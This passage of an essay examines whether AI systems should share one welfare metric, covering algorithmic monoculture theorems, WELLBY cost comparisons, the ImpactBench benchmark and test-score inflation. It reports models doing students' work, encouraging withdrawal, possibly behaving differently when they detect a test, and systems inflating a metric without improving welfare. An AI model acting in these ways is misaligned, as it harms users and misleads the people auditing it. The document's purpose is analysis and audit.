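| Ben, Ada, Cal | 1 | 19.05% | 18.81% |
| Ben, Cal, Ada | 2 | 9.52% | 8.55% |
| Cal, Ada, Ben | 2 | 9.52% | 8.55% |
| Cal, Ben, Ada | 3 | 4.76% | 3.89% |

The shared ranking puts Ada first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private one, so a firm hiring alone should buy the shared ranking.

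If both firms buy it, they hire the top two people on the same list, and they miss Ada whenever she comes last, which happens 8.55% + 3.89% = 12.44% of the time.

If both firms use private rankings, they miss Ada only when both evaluators undervalue her. Either the first firm hires Ben (28.6%) and the second prefers Cal to Ada (23.8%), or the first hires Cal (14.3%) and the second prefers Ben to Ada (33.3%). The total probability is 0.286 × 0.238 + 0.143 × 0.333, or 11.6%. Each private evaluator is worse on its own, but the second can catch the first one's mistake.

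The next table gives the average value of a firm's hire for each combination of choices.

| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 4.99 | 4.74 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whichever ranking the other firm uses. Both therefore choose it and get 4.74 each, although they would get 4.78 each if both kept their own evaluators. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower. The firms' combined total would be highest, about 9.7, if only one of them used the shared ranking, but the other would then want to switch to it.

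### Why the result is general

The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates available. If both conditions hold, then for any private accuracy, some higher shared accuracy produces the dilemma.

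Suppose a firm's competitor uses the shared ranking, and that ranking is only as accurate as the firm's own. The firm prefers its own ranking because it does equally well with either if it hires first, and if it hires second, an independent judgment is better than taking the second name on the competitor's list. If the shared ranking were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer it, so at some accuracy in between the firm is indifferent.

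At that point, a firm whose competitor uses the shared ranking does equally well using that ranking or its own. But by the condition about weaker competition, its own ranking would serve it better if the competitor also used a private one. Both firms therefore do better with private rankings than with the shared one. If the shared ranking improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, even though both would still be better off with private rankings.

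In the example with Ada, the dilemma occurs when the shared φ is between about 2.13 and 2.29. Below that range, a firm would keep its own evaluator if its competitor used the shared one. Above it, the shared ranking is accurate enough that both firms gain from using it.

The known losses are mostly small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and normally distributed noise, sharing an algorithm reduces the value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which bad hires cost more than they produce and sharing an algorithm turns a total gain into a total loss.

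The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of noisy rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted random draw from the remaining candidates, using a new ranking gives the second firm no better a hire, on average, than taking the next name on the first firm's list, so sharing a ranking does no harm. With 15 candidates and one common type of noise, the second firm can do better by copying its competitor's ranking than by using a separate, equally accurate one. The theorem shows that a better ranking doesn't always produce better hires, but it doesn't show that sharing a ranking usually makes them worse.

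### What happens with many firms

With many firms, the advantage of separate judgments can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market in which each applicant has a true value v that every firm would like to know. Firms that share an algorithm all see v plus the same random error, while firms with separate algorithms each see v plus an independent error. There are fewer places than applicants, and the market settles into a state in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. All firms then have the same cutoff, so an applicant gets a place if their highest estimate is above it.

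In a mathematical model of hiring where each firm uses its own algorithm, the market provably ends up hiring only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, as if every firm knew everyone's true value. When all firms share one algorithm, its mistakes remain no matter how many firms there are. This holds even if the separate algorithms are much noisier than the shared one.

The theorem requires the highest of many errors to be almost predictable. Suppose Alice's true value is 0.6, Bob's is 0.5, and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With one estimate each, Bob scores higher than Alice about 40% of the time. With 100 estimates each, both will almost certainly have at least one error close to the maximum of 0.5. Their highest estimates will then be close to 1.1 and 1.0, and Bob's will exceed Alice's about once in 80,000 times.

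The condition holds, roughly, when large errors become rare faster than they do in an exponential distribution. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses when the errors have a long tail. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a place becomes the same regardless of merit, because an applicant's highest estimate depends mainly on whether one firm made an enormous error in their favor. Long tails also produced the worst failures when a single system selected the highest scores on a proxy, for much the same reason.

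Peng and Garg tested the theory on census records from Texas. They used statistical models that each predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold from two facts about that person. Five simulated firms, each with 1,000 places, chose among 13,593 people. In 47 of 50 sets of five models, the firms selected more high earners when each used a different model than when they all shared any one of the five. The result was weaker on records from California, where different models beat every shared model in only 19 of 50 sets, though they beat the average shared model in 44.

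Applicants may still prefer a shared algorithm. Anyone who passes one firm's cutoff passes every firm's, so everyone who gets a place gets it at their first-choice firm. Separate algorithms also favor people who can send many applications, because each application is another chance of a lucky score.

### How much independence there was to lose

Hedden and Raghavan make three replies to these results, which include the two-firm theorem that Raghavan coauthored. One reply is that real judgments were never independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents. Different companies' algorithms often learn from overlapping data and process the same résumés.

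This reply is strong. If each firm's error is again a shared part c plus a part u of its own, an applicant's highest estimate is v + c plus the highest u. As the number of firms grows, the highest u becomes nearly the same for every applicant, so the market selects the people with the highest v + c, which corrects the private errors but leaves the shared ones in place.

When AI systems share one welfare metric, they also share its errors. But if a hundred separate metrics would have come from similar surveys and theories, the systems would have shared most of those errors anyway, so using one metric adds little shared error.

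### A limit on the damage

Their next reply is that firms can choose, so if a shared ranking is bad enough, some firm will profit by abandoning it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much value can be lost when firms choose their own rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the two-firm theorem with Raghavan.) The result covers any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. In an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching rankings on its own, the best possible total value of hires is never more than twice the total the firms actually get. In the example with Ada, it is about 1.02 times that total.

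The proof compares whom each firm would hire under the best arrangement with whom it hires in the equilibrium. In the equilibrium, the person a firm would have hired under the best arrangement is either already taken by an earlier firm or still available.

If the people already taken account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half of that total, since those people have all been hired. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use under the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best total.

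No smaller bound would hold in every case. In one example, a huge pool of worthless candidates contains two good ones of nearly equal value. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first and orders everyone else at random. Another puts both in random positions near the top. If all the firms use the first ranking, they will almost certainly miss the second-best candidate, though the other ranking would have found both. A firm that switched alone would lose slightly more from its reduced chance of hiring the best candidate than it would gain from its chance of hiring the runner-up.

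Hedden and Raghavan take the bound to mean that the option of sharing can do only modest harm. Losing half the value of everyone hired would be a large harm, but the case that comes near the bound is contrived, and the more ordinary examples lose a few percent at most.

The bound is less reassuring for welfare metrics because they can violate its assumptions. It assumes that firms are free to choose their ranking, which they would not be if a regulator required every system to use one metric. It assumes that no hire has negative value, but bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. It also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to favor the better one as the worse one. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to reverse some pairs as to get them right, the bound rises from 2 to 5. With unlimited bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number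 of firms. A metric that leaves out friendship would have this kind of bias, because it would regularly rank a lucrative but isolating job above a better one whose main advantage was good company.

### One score made from many

The remaining reply is that a shared score can combine many judgments. If someone averages all the firms' separate estimates and gives every firm the result, the firms become a monoculture that still uses all their information.

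Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate, and its error had a standard deviation of 0.5. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, with an independent error of the same standard deviation. In the pooled monoculture, all firms shared the average of those estimates. They ran the simulation with firms that hired one person each in turn, and with firms that filled ten jobs each at the same time.

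For every number of firms, the pooled score produced the best hires. Separate estimates were almost as good, and the single shared estimate was somewhat worse. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the error's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.5/√25 = 0.1, which raises the correlation between score and true value from 0.89 to 0.995. The separate firms collectively had the same information, but each used only its own part.

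So one can object to sharing one noisy judgment without objecting to sharing a score. But Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that producing a pooled score is practical, because someone would have to do all the data collection and modeling that the separate firms would have done. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media posts, and each source may add too little to the other to justify combining them. Pooling the judgments of human managers would require asking every manager about every candidate, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an algorithm.

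They expect competition to help in hiring, since a firm that looks for new information can hire good people whom the shared score has missed. Developers who are obliged to raise a shared welfare metric lack this incentive. Suppose one discovers that its users suffer from a lack of quiet, which the metric ignores. The developer gets no credit for giving them quiet until the people in charge of the metric add it. Other developers would therefore have little reason to look for omissions, and over time the pooled score would have no separate judgments left to combine.

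### Options that nobody tries again

A decision-maker also sees the results only of the options it chooses, so it learns nothing about the ones it passes over. Hedden and Raghavan consider this limit on learning perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They study it as a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and sees only the result of the machine they play.

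Suppose that home visits relieve loneliness for 50% of people and walking groups relieve it for 70%, but nobody knows these figures. A town has tried each once, and only the visit worked. An AI adviser that always recommends the option with the best average so far will recommend visits. Walking groups have an average of zero, and the average for visits can never fall that low after one success, however many later visits fail. The adviser will therefore never recommend a walking group again, though walking groups are better.

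Such an adviser is called greedy, because it never gives up anything now to learn. In Hedden and Raghavan's model, greedy choosers arrive one after another and pick one of two options. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results. In the monoculture, each chooser also sees the results of all earlier choosers, while in the polyculture, choosers belong to separate groups and see only the earlier results from their own group. At the end, an observer pools everyone's results and picks the option with the higher average. Hedden and Raghavan prove that if the process runs long enough, the observer is more likely to fail to identify the better option under monoculture than under polyculture.

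Greedy choosers eventually settle on one option for good. Let p be the chance, given the starting sample, that they settle on the worse one. Under monoculture, the observer fails with probability p. With k separate groups, the observer fails only if all of them settle on the worse option, which has probability pᵏ. If even one group settles on the better option while others settle on the worse, the observer gets plenty of evidence about both. For p = 0.2 and five groups, the chance of failure falls from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. In simulations with 1,000 choosers, failures also became rarer as the number of groups rose.

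Separation helps only against bad luck that comes after the shared start. In the loneliness example, the first two trials make p equal to 1, and 1⁵ is 1, so five separate towns that started from those trials would all stay with visits. If AI developers all begin with the same mistaken belief about welfare, dividing them into groups may not correct it. The theorem also concerns what the observer can find out, while a town that has settled on visits keeps getting the worse option until someone shows it the other towns' results.

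Hedden and Raghavan list several things that weaken the objection in practice:

- Companies such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn don't always show users the option they currently rate highest. They experiment, even though each user might prefer the best guess.
- A little variety among people can supply enough experiments for everyone. It may be sufficient that some have unusual tastes, ignore the recommendations or enjoy taking risks.
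- Limited places force some exploration. When 30 firms agree on who is best, 29 of them still have to hire somebody else.
- A shared algorithm can start with the pooled information of all the separate ones.

A simulation tested the last two points with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm could see how all the hired candidates performed. Separate algorithms still hired better candidates than an ordinary shared one, and an observer could learn more from their results. The pooled version hired considerably better candidates than either, and the observer learned about as much from it as from the separate algorithms.

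In the bandit model, everyone agrees on what counts as a success. The theorem therefore supports letting systems try different things, which is compatible with measuring all the results in the same way. A hundred AI systems could try to improve the same loneliness score by different methods, and the common score would help people see which methods worked. But the model cannot represent doubt about the score itself.

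### Experiments of living

People are unsure what makes a life go well, and they find out partly by living. John Stuart Mill based a defense of individual freedom on this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, it is useful for them to try different ways of life, as it is to hold different opinions, provided they don't injure others. He called these attempts "experiments of living". He expected only a few to improve on established practice, but he thought human life would stagnate without those few.

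A shared welfare metric could make such experiments rarer. Suppose that people who leave office jobs to run small farms are less satisfied for the first five years and much more satisfied from the tenth year on, and that nobody knows this yet. An AI adviser that maximizes WELLBYs over five years will advise against farming. If every adviser uses the same metric and most people take the advice, few will farm for ten years, and researchers will have little data they could use to correct the metric. If advisers used different metrics, some would probably recommend farming.

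Mill's objections to following custom also apply to metrics. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. The custom may also not suit someone with an unusual character or circumstances. A better metric could reduce these problems. But Mill also held that people develop judgment only by making choices, so someone who follows a good custom merely because it is the custom gains no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best. A more accurate metric would not solve this problem and might make it worse, since people have less reason to think for themselves when the advice is always good.

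Mill thought it absurd for people to ignore what earlier generations had learned. A defender of a welfare metric can agree and treat the metric as a record of that experience, which people are free to consult and reject. In practice, that freedom depends on whether any available AI system would help them do something the metric scores badly.

### When a score becomes the goal

Mill worries that people will stop testing the current answer, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture* (2024), worries that they will come to want whatever the score measures. Value capture happens when a person or group takes a value from outside and lets it govern their decisions without adapting it to their own situation. That value is typically a simplified or numerical version of something richer they cared about before. For example, two friends who wore step counters on a long European vacation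 with one of Nguyen's relatives skipped the opera because it involved too few steps.

Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, some specialized in research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. The schools also had a financial reason to change, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the ranking.

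Governments can fixate on a metric even when no concrete reward depends on it. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators issued it with a long report on how much it oversimplified, but governments largely ignored the report and became intent on raising their rank.

Nguyen thinks value capture does harm because people live better when they adjust their values to fit themselves. When he began rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and it made him miserable. He began to love the sport when he looked instead for elegant climbs he could do with control. If he had kept to the scale, he might have concluded that climbing was not for him.

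He also doubts that a better metric would solve the problem. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so that officials can add up numbers from places they know nothing about. In medieval England, people measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so deciding its size took local knowledge. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easier to administer but less informative about how well a family could live on it. A welfare metric for every AI system would have to be more like the acre, uniform but less informative about local conditions.

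One objection is that people can revise a metric, and Nguyen accepts much of this. Someone who uses a step counter to get healthier, asks after a few months whether it is working, and abandons it if it isn't has not been captured by it. By the same reasoning, a society that regularly compared its welfare metric with its wider values, and changed the metric when the two diverged, would keep its proxy under control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly find that regular updates can keep an incomplete proxy useful.

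But revising a common metric conflicts with the reasons for having one. If the people who maintain it change the weights every year, scores are hard to compare from year to year, and developers have to retrain their systems. If they change the weights every twenty years, a mistake can affect someone's entire childhood. To revise the weights, they also need evidence from outside the metric, such as complaints, novels, religious traditions, or the lives of people who ignored its advice, and that evidence becomes scarcer as more systems optimize the same score.

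Some metrics leave more room than others for people to differ about what matters. A formula with six fixed weights commits everyone to one view until someone changes the formula. Life satisfaction commits them to less, because respondents apply their own standards and can change them without anyone rewriting the question. A man who gives up ambition for family life can keep answering honestly on the same scale. This protects people only as long as the systems trying to raise their answers don't also shape their standards.

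## What a common metric lets people compare and audit

People can correct an AI system that harms its users only if they notice the harm. A common measure helps them notice because developers can't each choose the test that makes their own product look best.

There are many tests to choose from. In May 2026, mpathic, a company founded by clinicians, tested how chatbots handle conversations about suicide risk. Its report, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), found that no model led on every dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful responses. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have advertised their model truthfully by citing a different result.

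Aligned AI (2026) announced in a press release that its assistant was the least biased of all the models tested on the AllFaith Benchmark, which researchers at four universities built to examine answers about religion and ethics. The assistant brought a religious perspective into 92% of its answers to everyday ethical questions, while the other models did so in 19% to 26%. The company had no part in designing or scoring the benchmark, and it discloses that its own results came from a separate run. But readers can learn from the announcement only how the assistant did on the subject the company chose to publicize, not whether it is good for people.

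When developers choose which test results to report, many of them can claim first place even if their models are equally good. Suppose ten tests each rank ten such models at random, one from each developer. A given developer comes first on at least one test with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so on average six or seven of the ten can report a first place. A developer can also hide a decline by switching tests between versions of its model. Developers can do neither if an outsider runs the same test on every version of every model.

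### The case for one crude number

Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who started the United Nations' Human Development Reports, wanted a single score, even though a long report with many tables would also allow comparisons and would describe people's lives better. He thought people would look respectfully at the tables and then go back to gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP, because it was convenient. Amartya Sen, who helped him devise the Human Development Index, recalls their argument in an essay for the 1999 report. Sen doubted that one number could represent anything as complicated as human development. Haq agreed that it would be crude, but he wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" that reflected more of how people live.

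Sen came to think Haq had been right, and that the index had drawn attention to the rest of the report. Nguyen uses the same index as an example of governments fixating on a rank and ignoring the report. Both can be right about different readers, and either way the index drew attention that the tables alone would not have.

Haq's argument applies well to AI companies, which already have daily users and revenue as convenient metrics. A manager who receives a forty-page study of users' wellbeing and a chart showing 4% more daily users will probably act on the chart. A welfare score could at least be added to that chart, so the manager would see it alongside the number of daily users.

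### Comparing unlike services

In British policy appraisal, officials can use WELLBYs as a common unit to compare very different programs. They divide each program's cost by the number of WELLBYs it produces.

Suppose a council is choosing among three AI services. Their developers report pounds of debt cleared, minutes of exercise and hours of conversation, which nobody can rank against one another. The table compares the services by their effects on life satisfaction, using invented figures.

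| Service | Rise in life satisfaction | Years it lasts | WELLBYs per person | Cost per person | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt adviser | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | £360 | £800 |
| Exercise coach | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | £60 | £300 |
| Companion app | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | £30 | £1,200 |

The debt adviser helps each user most, but the exercise coach produces the most wellbeing per pound. With £1 million, the council could buy about 3,300 WELLBYs from the coach, 1,250 from the debt adviser or 830 from the companion app. The council can rank the three services this way without putting a price on a WELLBY.

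The calculation also shows people which assumptions to dispute. If the debt adviser's benefits last four years instead of 1.5, each user gains 1.2 WELLBYs and the cost falls to £300 per WELLBY, the same as the coach's. The debt adviser's developer can argue that the benefits last four years, but it has to produce evidence.

### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

All of this assumes that a one-point rise means about the same thing wherever it happens. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur tested one part of that assumption, that the steps on the scale are equal in size. They measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range.

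Their experiments found that most people space the steps of a scale nearly evenly. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 published papers to test the effect of slight unevenness. About a quarter of the wellbeing results from leading economics journals could reverse direction under some plausible spacing, compared with about 60% if any spacing was allowed. Precise estimates, and those from natural experiments, were less likely to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to spacing. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible spacings.

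This is awkward for the WELLBY, because comparing costs depends on relative sizes. Suppose the lowest of the ten steps is worth one and a half times the highest, and the steps in between shrink evenly. That scale scores only about 0.04 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. If one AI service moves people from 3 to 4 for £1,000 and another moves people from 7 to 8 for £900, the £900 service is better value when the steps are equal. On the slightly uneven scale, the step from 3 to 4 is worth 1.2 times the step from 7 to 8, so the £1,000 service is better value, although both services still help people.

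Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues point out that most research on self-reported wellbeing assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. They propose adding calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everybody. If two people look at the same gray circle and one rates its darkness 4 while the other rates it 6, researchers learn something about how each person uses the scale.

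For the WELLBY, the problem is people like Ines, whose answers change less than other people's. Random assignment helps because, if researchers randomly give half a town one AI coach and half another, both groups will contain about the same share of people like Ines, so the comparison is fair on average. It may not be fair if one coach was tested in Norway and the other in Japan.

Researchers disagree about how serious the remaining problem is. *A Happy Probability* (2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that any departures from an even, shared scale are small enough that few practical conclusions would need to change. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring, based on long interviews with 100 people about how they arrived at their answers. Its findings are compatible with Caspar Kaiser's study with Lepinteur,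 because people can use evenly spaced steps and still mean different things by a 7. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers had never used current global data to establish that the usual questions are comparable across countries.

Comparing welfare across decades is also difficult because people judge their lives against a changing world. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, combined Americans' ratings of their present and past lives to estimate how far the meaning of the rating scale had shifted. After correcting for the shift, they found that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the raw answers had stayed flat. If this is right, someone who used uncorrected answers to track AI's effect on welfare over thirty years could miss a large improvement or decline.

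Even if every step on a scale were equal, analysts would still have to decide how much each step should count. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a survey that asked 2,068 British adults this question in August 2025. The researchers set the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units and asked respondents to rate each higher step up to 9. If people gave the step from 7 to 8 50 units, an analyst could count it as half as important as the step from 2 to 3. This weight would be an ethical judgment rather than a correction for how people use numbers, though it would change a ranking of AI systems in the same way as a correction.

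The scale works best for comparing systems that researchers have randomly assigned to people within one population. In that setting, it can show fairly reliably which system helps and which harms. Rankings by value for money need more caution, and international rankings need even more.

### Ten models on one test

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners released in October 2026, compares what AI models do in conversation instead of asking people how they feel. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) drew on 26 benchmarks to write 809 metrics, each a yes-or-no question about one behavior. A model passes if it shows the good behavior described in 460 of the metrics, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or avoids the harmful behavior described in the other 349, such as encouraging someone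 to withdraw from other people.

A language model wrote three situations for each of the 809 metrics. The researchers ran each situation on ten models, once with a teenage user and once with an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns and applied pressure at planned moments. For example, a student might mention a looming deadline to tempt the model into doing the work. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read each conversation and decided whether the behavior had occurred.

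The models did the good things in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful things in 53.1%. Pass rates for avoiding harm ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a much wider range than the 59.2% to 75.1% for doing good.

The common test also showed a weakness shared by the models. On learning and skill development, they passed 45.9% of the tests for good behavior and 16.3% of the tests for avoiding harm, the lowest figures of all 14 subject areas. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 began by asking a university student for ideas and ended by supplying a whole essay "ready to paste in". A developer that tested only its own model might have found this fault, but could not have known that its competitors' models shared it.

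ImpactBench presents its results as an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall, with a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+, with 0.69. But Luna gets an F for promoting learning and Sonnet 5 gets a D−, so a parent who wants a homework helper would have a slight reason to prefer the model with the worse overall grade. The letters also depend on the cutoffs chosen for each grade. An illustrative label on the home page of MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* gives a score of 0.70 a B+, a higher grade than Luna gets for 0.71.

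An overall grade needs a weighting, although MIT Media Lab says that ImpactBench imposes no single one. The two overall scores match the share of all conversations that each model passed, so benchmarks with more metrics count more. A Stanford list of possible harms supplied 149 metrics and a financial benchmark supplied 15, so the Stanford list counts about ten times as much. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recalculated the results with every benchmark counting equally. The table shows how often six of the ten models avoided harm under each weighting, and where they ranked among all ten.

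| Model | Conversations count equally | Benchmarks count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% (10th) | 25.8% (10th) |

Luna and Sonnet 5 swap ranks when the weighting changes, but no reasonable weighting is likely to give DeepSeek V4 Flash a good rank. On good behavior, all ten models keep the same order under both weightings, though Terra leads Luna so narrowly that dropping either of two benchmarks reverses their order. A model's rank on a single subject can differ greatly from its overall rank. GLM-5.2, for example, is ninth for good behavior overall but first on a benchmark of support for creativity.

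An average can also include very little evidence about the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, and found 332 that concerned mental health. Of those, 26.8% were about postpartum depression and only three (0.9%) were about psychosis. A model could fail all three without visibly changing its overall score.

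### How far to trust the judge

Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of ImpactBench's conversations. When several of them had rated the same conversation, the automated judge agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time, compared with about half the time expected by chance. This comparison covered only four of the 809 metrics, with nine conversations for each.

The experts agreed less with one another than the judge agreed with their majority. Depending on the metric, two experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. They agreed least about whether a model was supporting a student's learning or doing the work for the student, which is part of the area where the models seem weakest. The fault probably exists, since finished essays are hard to interpret any other way, but the exact figure of 16.3% is less certain.

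The results may also be biased toward OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models drafted the metrics, wrote the situations, played the users and judged the results, and the top four models for good behavior are also theirs. Luna, the judge, was also one of the models tested. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders often overrate models from their own company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may simply behave better, but a second judge from another company would help show whether they do.

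Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that their failure rates do not apply to ordinary conversations, because the simulated users were trying to make the models fail. They add that some models may have detected the test and behaved differently. The metrics are also proxies, so passing a test of support for autonomy does not show that anyone became more autonomous.

### Holding developers to a prediction

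A common measure also lets governments set conditions on their support for AI companies. The Oxford Internet Institute argues that the public already subsidizes these companies through tax breaks, direct funding and privileged access to land, water, electricity and data. Its paper *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026) proposes that European governments require a company seeking a subsidy to predict measurable benefits for people's happiness, and then hold it to the prediction. The paper focuses on three things psychologists associate with happiness: close relationships, a sense of competence, and autonomy.

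A company that must predict its product's effects in advance has much less freedom to choose a flattering test later. If it predicts that its tutor will make students feel more competent, it cannot afterwards claim success because their friendships improved. The weakness is that the company's money would then depend on the measure, so it would have every reason to optimize for it, even if a regulator thinks of it as an audit.

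Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find when everyone relies on one algorithm, because its ranking leads directly to the outcomes. With several algorithms, an outcome can depend on how they interact. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, while Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B has no job. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A, Firm 1 takes B, and C has no job. To explain B's exclusion, an investigator would need to know which firm hired first as well as how each firm ranked the candidates.

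Separate algorithms also take more work to audit. An auditor needs about 3,100 test applications to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an algorithm approves 45% of one group and 50% of another. Auditing 100 different algorithms would take about 310,000 applications.

This advantage carries over only partly to a shared welfare metric. An auditor who finds that the metric undervalues friendship has found a fault in every system that optimizes it. But the hundred systems may still be different programs that mistreat people in different ways, so auditors would have to test each one.

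### The same unit for different things

Numbers can share a unit without being comparable, as three 2026 trials of AI tutors show. Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a tutor that adds 5 points has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

| Trial | Setting | Outcome | Effect |
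|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Schools in Sierra Leone, eight weeks, with teachers leading | Math scores | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Learning gains on Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small, and similar without the AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Courses by 30 instructors at an American university | Final course grades | −0.37 |

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* equates its result with more than a year of typical progress. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* finds that students rarely used the AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compares sections of the same course.

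The difference of 0.63 standard deviations between 0.26 for Google's tutor and −0.37 for the other means almost nothing. The outcome was a math score after eight weeks in one trial and a final grade in the other, and a standard deviation among Sierra Leonean schoolchildren is a different amount of knowledge from one among American undergraduates. Students also used the tutor with a teacher in charge in one trial and at their own discretion in the other. To rank the tutors, researchers would have to assign them at random to similar students and give everyone the same exam.

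Converting the results to WELLBYs would not solve the problem. The measure leaves out children, and even for the undergraduates, a change in life satisfaction over one term would be weak evidence of whether they had learned anything they could use later.

### Why a target cannot audit itself

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could feed failures on measures like theirs back into training. This might well improve the models, but it would also turn an audit measure into a training target, and outsiders could then no longer learn from the scores what they learn now.

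To see why, let M be the metric, W the welfare it stands for and e the error, so that M = W + e. When developers optimize M, it changes by

ΔM = ΔW + Δe

If M rises by 1 point, welfare may have risen by 1 point, or the systems may have found ways to raise the score without changing welfare. Measuring M more often or more precisely cannot distinguish the two cases. An auditor needs another measure, A = W + v, whose error v the systems have had no incentive to influence. If v stays about the same, then ΔA is close to ΔW, and ΔM − ΔA is roughly the part of the rise that was inflation.

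American schools provide the best-known example of this subtraction. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded schools for raising scores on a new state test. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared those scores with Kentucky's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test. Only a sample of students takes the federal test and schools gain nothing from doing well on it, so teachers had little reason to prepare students for it. Fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while their federal scores did not rise. In mathematics, both scores rose over four years, but the state scores rose about four times as much.

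Someone who saw only the state test would have concluded that Kentucky had transformed its schools. The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, so part of the difference could reflect real learning that the federal test missed. But Kentucky had modeled its test partly on the federal one, so it is hard to explain a fourfold difference that way.

An earlier study by Koretz and colleagues, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), found the same thing in a school district that replaced its test. Third-graders' average in mathematics fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to it. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of students, who scored about half a school year below the district's results from when that test counted. The students had mostly exchanged skill at one test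 for skill at another, rather than gaining half a year of mathematics.

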